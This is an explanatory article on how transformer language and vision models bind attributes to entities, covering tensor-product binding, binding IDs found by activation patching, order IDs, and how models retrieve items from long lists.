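# How transformers bind attributes to entities, and why binding breaks

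## What binding is and what a transformer has to do it with

Binding is the representation of which attribute belongs to which entity in a text or image. An entity is the thing described, such as a person, a coloured shape, or a section of a document. An attribute is a property or requirement of that thing, such as living in France, being red, or having to be in French. If a model reads "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand" and then places Bob in France, it has attached an attribute from the text to the wrong entity, an error called misbinding. The model still has both people and both countries but has lost the pairing between them.

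Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models and most systems that interpret images, have no component built for binding. They learn to bind during training, and they sometimes fail. Researchers study how they do it by changing the numbers inside a running model and observing how its answers change. This requires full access to the model, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The largest in these studies have 72 billion parameters, and all are older and weaker than the best commercial systems.

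### Two scenes, one list of features

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses two pictures to state the binding problem. One contains a red square and a blue circle, and the other contains a blue square and a red circle. A list of features would be the same for both pictures: red, blue, square, circle.

Suppose a network codes colours as red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and shapes, in a separate pair of units, as square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). It represents a scene by adding up the colours and adding up the shapes. A red square with a blue circle then gives (1, 1) for colour and (1, 1) for shape, and so does a blue square with a red circle. Later stages of the network receive identical inputs in the two cases, so they cannot recover which colour belongs to which shape. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber,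 2020) illustrates the same ambiguity, known as the superposition catastrophe, with a red apple and a green pear. It traces the problem's first appearance in work on neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn the point into a measurement. They describe a scene by a feature code F, which lists the features present, and by an object code O, which lists the objects present, each object being a particular combination of features. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the reverse. If Z is a model's internal representation of the scene, the binding information in Z is what it reveals about the objects over and above what it reveals about the features:

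I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

where I stands for mutual information, measured in bits. If the two scenes above are equally likely, the features carry 0 bits, since they never vary, and the objects carry 1 bit. That single bit is the binding. In fuller scenes the gap is wide. Huang and colleagues generated images with 18 coloured shapes each, from a stock of eight colours and eight shapes, and in their test set the features account for only 7.0 of the 39.9 bits needed to specify the objects.

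One remedy is to give every combination its own unit, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. The two scenes then activate different units, but eight colours and eight shapes already require 64 of them. The network also codes red squares and red circles in unrelated ways, so it cannot transfer what it learns about red from one to the other.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a more general construction. To bind two vectors, multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, which yields a table of products. To represent several bindings at once, add their tables. Red times square puts a 1 in the red row and the square column; blue times circle puts a 1 in the blue row and the circle column. The sums now differ:

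| | Red square and blue circle: square column | Red square and blue circle: circle column | Blue square and red circle: square column | Blue square and red circle: circle column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With vectors this simple, the table amounts to one unit per combination. Smolensky's method has the advantage of working for any vectors, including codes in which every unit helps represent every colour. It also lets us recover the parts. Multiplying the table by the vector for square returns the square's colour, which is (1, 0) for the scene with the red square and (0, 1) for the scene with the blue square.

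Retrieval gets harder as the vectors become more alike. Suppose the vector for circle is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), so it overlaps with the vector for square, (1, 0). The table for the red square and blue circle then has a red row of (1, 0) and a blue row of (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the vector for square gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus some unwanted blue. Smolensky proved that, for vectors of equal length, the unwanted amount equals the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives (1, 0), which is pure red. Such a readout vector exists whenever the shape vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but the network has to find it.

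*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real model shares codes across objects or keeps a separate code for each combination of features. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) from early 2025. Each image showed one coloured shape, and the paper compared the model's internal vectors for every pair of objects. Shared codes should make a red square moderately similar to a red circle, while separate codes should make it no more similar to a red circle than to a blue one. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the prediction for shared codes and at 0.63 with the prediction for separate ones. This makes fully separate codes unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Smolensky-style multiplication, since tables built from overlapping vectors would also show moderate similarity between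 objects that share one feature.

### From perception to symbols

The problem reached machine learning from psychology. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that human vision registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, early and in parallel across the visual field, but joins them into objects only where attention is directed, one location at a time. They called attention the "glue" that joins the features. Without it, features may combine at random into misbindings called "illusory conjunctions".

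In their first experiment, six people searched for a target on cards of 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters, where the distractors were brown Ts and green Xs. When the target was a green T, which shares its colour with half the distractors and its shape with the rest, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a scanning rate of about 60 milliseconds per letter. When the target was any blue letter or any S, one feature was enough to identify it, and each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target. Psychologists have since found limits to the theory but still use it as the standard for assessing alternatives, according to a later review, *Multisensory Feature Integration*.

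In language, the same difficulty became an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. For the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set might contain John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. But the same set also represents the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because the features mark each person as agent or patient without recording which act that role belongs to.

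The obvious fix is to add richer features, such as being the one who loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a network would then need about as many basic features as a language has sentences. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. They granted that a network could bind by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine, but argued that the explanation would then lie in the symbols, with the network serving only as hardware.

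Smolensky developed tensor products in response to this attack. They offer a middle option, a single pattern of activity with no part set aside for Mary, from which multiplication can still recover Mary's role. Smolensky also showed that multiplication is not enough if the network multiplies by the wrong thing. Suppose it stores the letter pairs ab and cd together and binds each letter to its position in its pair. It then holds a-first, b-second, c-first and d-second, which is also what it would hold for ad and cb. This is a small example of the difficulty Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. The labels "first" and "second" apply to both pairs, so the network needs a label that differs from one pair to the other.

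Greff and colleagues drew a similar requirement from a survey of the field. They divided the binding problem into three tasks: splitting the raw input into entities, keeping the information about each entity separate, and combining entities to draw inferences. They argued that the separation must not depend entirely on the entities' properties, or a network could not handle new combinations. The remedies they reviewed included tensor products and "slots", separate stores that each hold one object in a common format.

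They also held that existing networks could not bind flexibly, and that this was the main reason those networks generalised poorly. That judgement is out of date for language models. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that every sufficiently large model they studied in two open-weight families marks an entity and its attribute with a shared label, called a binding ID, although nobody designed the models to do this.

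### What a transformer works with

A transformer can hold an association in its weights, the numbers that training fixes for all inputs, or in its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Feng and Steinhardt's main test needs both. In the prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked for Bob's city. The model can recall from its weights that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, because that fact appeared many times in training. But the link between Bob and Thailand may exist only in this prompt. If the two countries are swapped, the right answer changes and the weights don't, so the binding must be in the activations.

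The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector called the residual stream. This vector initially encodes only the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. In LLaMA-30b, the model Feng and Steinhardt used for most of their experiments, the vector has 6,656 entries and passes through 60 layers. One part of each layer processes each position separately. Information moves between positions only through the other part, attention.

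Attention works by matching. From the residual stream at each position, the model computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the query at position i, forms its dot product with the key at each position j, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1:

weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Finally it averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more learned transformation, to the residual stream at position i. A query that matches one key much better than the others in effect copies the value from that position. Each layer runs many such operations side by side, and each of them is an attention head.

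Without the exponentials, attention does the same lookup as Smolensky's tensor product. Suppose one position has the key "square" and the value "red", another has the key "circle" and the value "blue", and the query is "square". Attention without the exponentials multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. The tensor product gets the same result by adding up the tables of value times key and multiplying the total by the query. The exponentials sharpen the choice, but only if the scores are far apart. Scores of 5 and 0 give weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the result is almost entirely red. Scores of 1 and 0 give 0.73 and 0.27, so the result is mostly red with some blue mixed in.

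The toy case is easy because each position already holds a shape together with its colour. In "Alice lives in France", the name and the country are at different positions, so the model must first link them. How it can do this is limited, because attention at a token in a language model can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show the consequence with the sentence "Tim loves tea". The model can carry information about Tim forward to the position of "tea", but it cannot carry information about tea back to the position of "Tim". When asked "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot find the name simply by searching for a position that contains information about tea, because the vector at "Tim" contains none.

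An image encoder cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and treats each as a token with its own vector. In a typical encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch, because a picture has no earlier and later. Many encoders also keep one extra token as a summary of the whole picture. A vision-language model then usually passes the patch vectors to a language model, which processes them alongside the words.

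### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest tool for finding a binding is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some fact, such as whether the input image contains a red square. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present in the vectors.

How much binding a probe finds depends on the probe's form as well as on the model. Huang and colleagues probed DINOv2-Large, an image encoder that Meta released in 2023, on their images of coloured shapes. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of a vector's entries, recovered 0.8% of the binding information beyond features from the summary token. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply entries together, recovered 37.9%, and a four-layer neural network recovered 42.4%. No probe could recover binding from a bare list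 of features, so the summary token must hold some of the pairing, though much of it seems to be missing. A probe that used a simplified form of attention, with a learned query but no learned keys or values, recovered 94.1% from the full set of patch vectors. A linear probe on the summary token alone would have suggested that the encoder hardly binds at all.

A successful probe can also mislead, because a model may contain information that doesn't affect what it does. Suppose a tiny network has to name the colour of the square. Its internal state is two numbers, both +1 when the square is red and −1 when it is blue. The output stage ignores the first number and answers "red" whenever the second is positive. A probe trained on the first number will always be right, even though that number doesn't affect the answer. Huang and colleagues warn that the binding they decoded may similarly be inaccessible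 to the model's own later processing.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses a given part of its internal state to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace that part of the state in one run with the corresponding part from the other, and see whether the answer changes. In the tiny network, replacing the first number in the red-square run with the −1 from the blue-square run leaves the answer as "red", but replacing the second number instead changes it to "blue". Only the second number causes the answer, which a probe could not have shown.

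To apply the method to the prompt about Alice and Bob, Feng and Steinhardt run the model on it and store the activations. They then run the model on another prompt of the same form, say with Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan. They replace the activations at one position in the first prompt with those from the second, for instance those at "France" with those at "Italy", and ask where each person lives. If Alice's city is still Paris, the replacement had no effect on the answer. If it becomes Rome while Bob's remains Bangkok, the activations at that position carried the country, and the model still links whatever country is there to Alice. Feng and Steinhardt also hold the activations at later positions of the prompt fixed instead of letting the model recompute them, because they want to know how the model uses the stored information, not how it built it up.

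Patching is also ambiguous. The vector at "Italy" contains the country, but it may also contain the country's place in the list and traces of the name that came before it, and a swap moves all of these together. A changed answer therefore shows that something in the vector matters, but not which part. Gur-Arieh and colleagues deal with this by building each pair of prompts so that every competing explanation of how the model finds its answer predicts a different word after the swap.

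## Binding IDs in language models

In LLaMA-30b, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found binding IDs, which act as tags. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" share one tag, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. Much of the later research on binding in language models builds on this work.

### The hypothesis

In the prompts about people and capitals, every name and country is a single token. Each prompt ends with a question and the opening of an answer, such as "Bob lives in the city of", which the model has to complete. To measure accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 such prompts and asked about every person in each.

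They proposed that the model solves the task in four steps, counting pairs from zero:

1. It gives pair k an abstract ID that depends only on k, not on who or what is in the pair.
2. At the entity's position, it stores the entity together with the ID.
3. At the attribute's position, it stores the attribute together with the same ID.
4. When a question names an entity, it returns the attribute whose ID matches the entity's.

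They also proposed that storing two things together is plain addition:

activations at entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activations at attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the content (Alice, or France) and b is the tag. The activations at a position are its residual stream at every layer, stacked together. The tag on an entity, b_E(0), need not be the same vector as the tag on its attribute, b_A(0), as long as the model has learned some way to match the two.

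The model could instead write Alice's name into the vector at "France", then answer a question about Alice by finding the country whose vector contains her name. Or it could store no link and, when asked, pick the first country after "Alice" in the text. These methods would give different answers if someone moved the activations around.

### Swapping and moving activations

If the vector at "France" holds only a country and a tag, a vector from the same place in another prompt should be able to replace it. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. In the example with Carol in Italy, copying the activations at "Italy" over those at "France" makes the model place Alice in Rome and leaves Bob in Bangkok. Copying Carol's activations over Alice's instead makes the model place Carol in Paris, although Carol and France never appeared in the same prompt. When both are copied, the model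 places Carol in Rome. Asked about Alice, whose activations have been overwritten, it gives roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate cities.

This counts against the idea that the model writes the name into the country's vector. If it did, the vector at "Italy" would have contained Carol's name, and a question about Alice would have had no match. But "Italy" and "France" are at the same position in their prompts, so the model could still be pairing names and countries by position.

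To test that, Feng and Steinhardt changed where the activations appear to be without changing the activations themselves. LLaMA and Pythia, the two families they studied, use rotary position codes, which make this possible. These models don't add a token's position to its residual stream. Instead, each layer rotates the query and the key by angles that depend on their positions just before comparing them:

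score = (R_m q) · (R_n k)

where R_m is the rotation for position m, where the query is, and R_n the rotation for position n, where the key is. Replacing R_n with the rotation for another position makes the key appear to sit there. Feng and Steinhardt used this to slide the two names past each other, one position at a time, until Alice appeared to stand where Bob had been and Bob where Alice had been. If the model paired each name with the nearest country, its answers should have switched. They hardly changed. Sliding the two countries past each other didn't switch the answers either. The paper calls this position independence.

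Moving the countries had one effect, which was that whichever country appeared later in the text gained probability, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias added to the binding, and suggest that it comes from the rotary codes, which tend to reduce attention to tokens further back. They correct for it by subtracting each candidate's typical score over all questions from its score on each question.

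Suppose that the model gives Paris a log-probability of −1.2 and Bangkok −1.0 when asked about Alice, and Paris −3.0 and Bangkok −0.2 when asked about Bob. Bangkok scores higher both times. But Paris averages −2.1 over the two questions and Bangkok −0.6. Subtracting these averages puts Paris ahead for Alice, 0.9 to −0.4, and Bangkok ahead for Bob, 0.4 to −0.9. The subtraction removes a general preference for Bangkok that had hidden the pairing. The paper uses the median instead of the average, and all the accuracies below include this correction. They therefore measure how well the activations preserve the pairing. A user who reads the model's uncorrected answers could see more mistakes.

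Position independence shows only that the model doesn't work out the pairs from positions when it answers. The activations kept their tags when they were moved, so the model could still have derived those tags from word order while reading. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tags do rest on a code for order (first, second, third).

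### Adding and subtracting tags

Copying whole activations moves the content and the tag together. To show that the tag is a separate vector, Feng and Steinhardt had to change it while leaving the content alone. They couldn't measure a tag directly, but they could estimate the difference between two tags. Over 500 samples, they took the activations at the second country in one prompt, subtracted the activations at the first country in another, and averaged the results. The countries vary at random, so their content cancels out, which leaves

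Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

The same procedure applied to names gives Δ_E. Adding Δ_A to the first country and subtracting it from the second should then exchange their tags. In the example with Alice and Bob, the stored activations change as follows:

| Position | Before | After exchanging the countries' tags |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) |
| France | f_A(France) + b_A(0) | f_A(France) + b_A(1) |
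| Bob | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) |
| Thailand | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0) |

Alice still has tag 0, but the country with tag 0 is now Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. If the names also swap tags, Alice and France both have tag 1, and the original answers should return.

Feng and Steinhardt scored the answers against the original text, so a successful exchange shows up as an accuracy near zero:

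| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries exchange tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names exchange tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both exchange tags | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors added to countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors added to names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors added to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

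The scoring compares only the two candidate cities, so a model that had lost the pairing would score about 0.5. An accuracy of 0.00 means the model picked the other person's city every time. The random vectors were as long as the real differences but had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Exchanging both sets of tags restores the answers, so the change can't simply have damaged the model's record of the text.

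The altered pairing also carries over into further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the prompt gives people's countries as before, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on. The model must work out which colour Elizabeth likes from the fact that she lives in the capital of France. Feng and Steinhardt used the larger LLaMA-65b for this test, and its accuracy was 0.73 for one person and 0.79 for the other. Exchanging one set of tags lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.28. A clean reversal would give about the same result in a model that already errs about a quarter of the time. Exchanging both sets restored accuracy to 0.71 and 0.77.

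### Why similar tags could cause misbinding

If tags are vectors, then vectors between and beyond the ones the model normally uses might also work as tags. Feng and Steinhardt tested this, this time in LLaMA-13b to save computation. From prompts with three pairs, they estimated how the second and third tags differ from the first. These two differences define a plane, with the first tag at (0, 0), the second at (1, 0) and the third at (0, 1). Then they took a prompt with two pairs and gave both the first tag, which removed the distinction between them and reduced accuracy to chance. Finally, they gave the two pairs tags from chosen points on the plane and checked whether the model answered correctly again.

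Accuracy recovered when the points were far enough apart, but stayed near 0.5 when they were close together. The points didn't have to coincide with the model's own tags, and even points outside the triangle formed by the three original tags worked. The model seems to use tags less like a fixed set of names and more like coordinates in a continuous region, which Feng and Steinhardt call the binding subspace.

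Binding could break when two tags are too similar. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the tags. If so, two similar tags would give both countries almost the same attention score, and a gap of only 0.2 between the scores gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The model may then attach the wrong country to Alice, even though both countries are intact in its activations. Feng and Steinhardt created the similar tags by hand, so their experiment shows that tags this similar would cause such errors, but not that they cause the errors people meet in ordinary use.

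Their method also couldn't locate the whole subspace, since it yielded only a few differences between tags. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) found a way to search for it in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They began with a prompt that paired two people with countries and moved the tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess. They then looked for changes that would restore the pairing. They added a vector x to one name and subtracted it from the other, did the same with a vector y for the countries, and defined F(x, y) as the average probability of the right answer. F is 0.5 with no change and rises if x and y match as tags. The second derivatives of F, taken once in x and once in y, form a matrix that measures how strongly each direction for names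 matches each direction for countries. The leading directions of that matrix give the estimated subspace.

When Feng and colleagues swapped two names' activations in a subspace of only about 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions, the model swapped the two people's countries. This worked for every pair in prompts about three people, although the researchers had found the subspace using only prompts about two. Swapping along random sets of directions couldn't change the pairing without also swapping the content. The researchers also used the subspace to measure how strongly any two tokens are bound, and built probes on that measure. In a prompt about three people, the measure didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, even though the swap worked for that pair. They attributed this to noise in their estimate, so it isn't evidence that the model was close to confusing the two people.

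### Other tasks and larger models

To test whether the tags work only for people and capitals, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences between tags in several other tasks. They then took capitals prompts with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, and replaced the existing differences between the tags with those from the other tasks.

| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy on the capitals task |
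|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| All the names first, then all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Shapes and their colours | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No difference added | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The prompts behind the 0.87 result put all the people and all the countries into one sentence, joined by "respectively". If the tag only recorded which sentence a word was in, everyone in such a prompt would have the same tag, and it couldn't have restored the pairing. The result for shapes suggests that the tags don't depend much on grammar either, since the question there gives a colour and asks for the shape.

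Biographies transfer poorly, probably because each one is typically a sentence long and the method changes the activations at only one token. In a separate test on biographies, copying a person's activations from another prompt worked as predicted, but copying a biography's did not, because the copy covered only the first token and the information is spread over many. Attributes in real text are often phrases or paragraphs, and there is much less evidence about those than about single words.

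Feng and Steinhardt also tried statements that join three terms, such as the name, country and hobby in "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Samuel from Italy likes swimming." They kept one term the same in both statements, asked about the second and had the model supply the third, in all six arrangements. Accuracy was 1.00 at the start, at most 0.03 after one swap of tags and at least 0.99 after both swaps. But because the statements shared a term, the link between the other two was enough to identify the answer. The test doesn't show how a model would handle a set that also included a Carol from Japan, where it would need both the name and the country to identify the hobby.

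The binding mechanism is clearer in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt gave models from the Pythia and LLaMA families prompts with three pairs, shifted every tag along by one pair, and checked whether the answers shifted too. The answers shifted more reliably in larger models, and only the larger models showed binding IDs at all. The comparison excludes LLaMA-65b because it required too much compute. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models may converge on the same way of representing such pairs, whatever their family.

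Size isn't the only route to these tags, however. Small networks trained from scratch on simple entity and attribute sequences also develop them when the training data are varied enough, as Li and Webb (2026) found in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*

### An exception and some limits

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model didn't use tags, a multiple-choice question about film reviews with the options placed before the review. A prompt might offer "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a review, and the model has to answer with the right letter. They used tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task.

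They took a second prompt with the same options in the same order but with the letters exchanged, so that A stood for negative and C for positive. Then they copied activations for the end of each line from the second prompt into the first, varying how much of the line they copied. Under the binding ID hypothesis, copying only the end of the option text should change nothing, because "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and its activations should hold the same content and the same tag. But copying just the last piece of the word and the space after it made the model switch letters almost every time.

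Those activations must therefore have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The model stores the label and the option text together at one position, and the activations at the label no longer affect the answer. They had ruled out a similar mechanism for Alice and France.

It is unclear why the model binds directly here, but the cause seems to be something about the task. Word order doesn't explain it, because the letter comes before the option just as the name comes before the country, so the model could have bound directly in the capitals task too. Instruction training alone doesn't seem to explain it either, since Feng and colleagues found working tags in Tulu-2-13b, a later model in the same line. However, a review classifier with two fixed options is a narrow case, and the paper examined only one model on it.

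Direct binding doesn't describe multiple choice in general either. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on the usual format, where four lettered options follow the question. They trained probes on school science questions to predict the winning option, which was already possible in the middle layers at the line break after the last option. They then shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place. At that line break, the same probes still identified the position of the winning text but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, near the model's output. These models appear to choose an option first and attach the letter afterwards. When the options come first, as in the film reviews, a model can't choose while it reads them, which may be why it stores each letter with its text instead.

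The remaining limits concern how widely the result applies. The prompts came from templates, although the probes that Feng and colleagues built on the binding subspace also worked, less accurately, on short stories. The models date from 2023 or earlier. Most importantly, three tags are easy to keep far apart, and the experiments never used more than three pairs, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out. They tested newer models on lists of twenty, where position becomes an unreliable guide to items in the middle and the models also use other ways to find them.

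## How a bound item is retrieved from a long list

In a short list, a model can find an attribute by its position. When asked where Bob lives, it can identify Bob as the second person in the text and return the second country. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as the prevailing view before their work. It explains retrieval well for lists of two or three pairs, but not for long ones.

### Order as an address

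Dai and colleagues looked for a code for order in Llama2-7B. Their prompts listed seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M...") and ended with an unfinished statement such as "Box Z contains the". From 1,000 prompts, they collected the residual stream at the box's name in that last statement and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In middle layers such as layer 8, the vectors lined up along one direction by the box's place in the list. This internal code for position is called an order ID.

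To test whether the model uses the code, Dai and colleagues moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the model answered "coffee" before the vector was moved. One step changed the answer to "stone", the second object in the list, and two steps changed it to "map", the third. Three steps gave "map" again, and four, five and six steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. Some objects are repeated or skipped because each place in the order covers a range of positions along the direction. They found the same pattern with other relations, such as who sells what, and in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

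This can be reconciled with position independence, Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the answers hardly change when Alice and Bob appear to trade places, because order among entities is different from token position. If the prompt begins with "I will find out that", every box moves five words further along, but Box Z is still the first box. Dai and colleagues added openings of various lengths and found that a box's coordinate on the order direction correlated strongly with its place in the list and almost not at all with the length of the opening. Feng and Steinhardt's test did not change the stored activations, so any order ID already in them stayed the same.

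An order ID isn't itself a binding. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the boxes and objects were scattered around, with no object in any box, the direction still coded their order almost as well. They examined only the vectors in the final statement, so their experiments don't show how the model writes order IDs as it processes the list, or how attention uses them later.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the process, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to name the drink that one of them believes is in a container. The paper describes retrieval as a "lookback":

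1. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as an order ID, to two places.
2. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information that a later question may call for.
3. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that information.
4. Attention turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. They match, so attention brings the stored information forward.

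The model uses two lookbacks to answer these questions. The first uses the order IDs of the person and the container to fetch the drink's order ID. The second uses that ID to fetch the drink.

If this is right, then between the two lookbacks the final token's vector should encode the drink's position in the list but not yet the drink itself. Suppose the story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story in which the answer was tea, the first drink mentioned there, and copied the vector at its final token into the original run. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model output "tea", so the vector already contained the drink. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the first drink in the original story, so it is what the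 model would retrieve there if the copied vector encoded "first drink".

They ran this test on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. They also analysed Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, which is far larger than the models in most work on binding. But every story had only two people and two drinks, so the model just had to distinguish the first from the second.

### Three ways to find the same item

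Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three bound items. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all released in 2024. They ran all nine on two tasks (objects in boxes, and musicians with their genres and instruments) and two of the smaller models on all ten tasks.

Three proposed retrieval mechanisms differ in what the model stores at the last token of the prompt, just before it fetches the answer. In positional retrieval, the model stores the group's place in the list. In lexical retrieval, it stores the word in the question and finds the item bound to it. In reflexive retrieval, it stores a pointer directly to the answer's token.

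With an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The paper therefore pairs prompts so that, after a single patch, each mechanism leads to a different word. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first.

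| What the copied vector mainly contains | Where it leads in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The place of the group in the list (second) | The second group, Joe and jam | jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | The item bound to Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | The token "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | No change | tea |

### Why a model needs a pointer to the answer

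Lexical retrieval works for "What does Tim love?" because the model can search for the food whose position carries Tim's name. It doesn't work for "Who loves tea?" because "Tim" comes before "tea" and a position can't attend to later ones, so the position of "Tim" has no information about tea.

The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem in three steps. While reading the list, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model attends from that word back to "tea" in the list, retrieves the pointer and passes it to the last token. It then follows the pointer to "Tim". Without the pointer, the model could rely only on position in the list.

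Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention between tokens in the boxes task. For a question like "What is in Box Q?", where the answer comes before the box in the list, blocking attention from the box's name in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. For the reverse question, "Which box is the medicine in?", they blocked attention from "medicine" in the question to every item in the list, in all layers, and accuracy was still 90%. The lexical signal doesn't depend on this attention because the question already contains the word to search for.

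However, the patching test doesn't show whether the copied vector contains a reflexive pointer. The pointer would lead to "pie", but "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the vector might contain the already retrieved word instead. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a food that doesn't appear in the original prompt. The patched model should output "cod" if the vector contains the answer itself, but not if it contains a pointer, because the original prompt has no "cod" to retrieve.

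This version of the experiment used Gemma-2-2b and questions about the first item in each group. The model did not give the absent word at the layer used in the main experiments, but it did one layer later. The later result shows that the model has no general way of suppressing words that aren't in the text, so the vector at the earlier layer must have held a pointer and not the answer.

### Where position fails

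In lists of twenty, the positional signal determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the first or last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the patched model's answers. There it still indicated the approximate position, but not a single group. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the position it indicated, so a signal for the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or eleventh.

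The model compensates for this with different signals, depending on where the answer sits within its group. It relies mostly on the reflexive signal when the answer comes first and on the lexical signal when it comes last. Both contribute when the answer is in the middle of a group of three.

The weakness grows with the number of groups. Longer lists also make longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of a list of twenty groups. The padding changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the amount of text. Probing supports this conclusion. The vectors of the first and last groups are easy to separate, while those of the middle groups overlap, and overlap more in longer lists.

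The 20% figure measures how often the model follows the positional signal when the patch makes the signals disagree, not how often it answers correctly. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently gave the item that both pointed to. In the task with boxes, accuracy was 98% before they blocked any attention. A model can therefore answer correctly about an item in mid-list even when its positional signal there is poor, as long as another signal is available.

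### A formula for the mixture

The paper combines the three signals in one formula, which gives a score to each group i in a list of n:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

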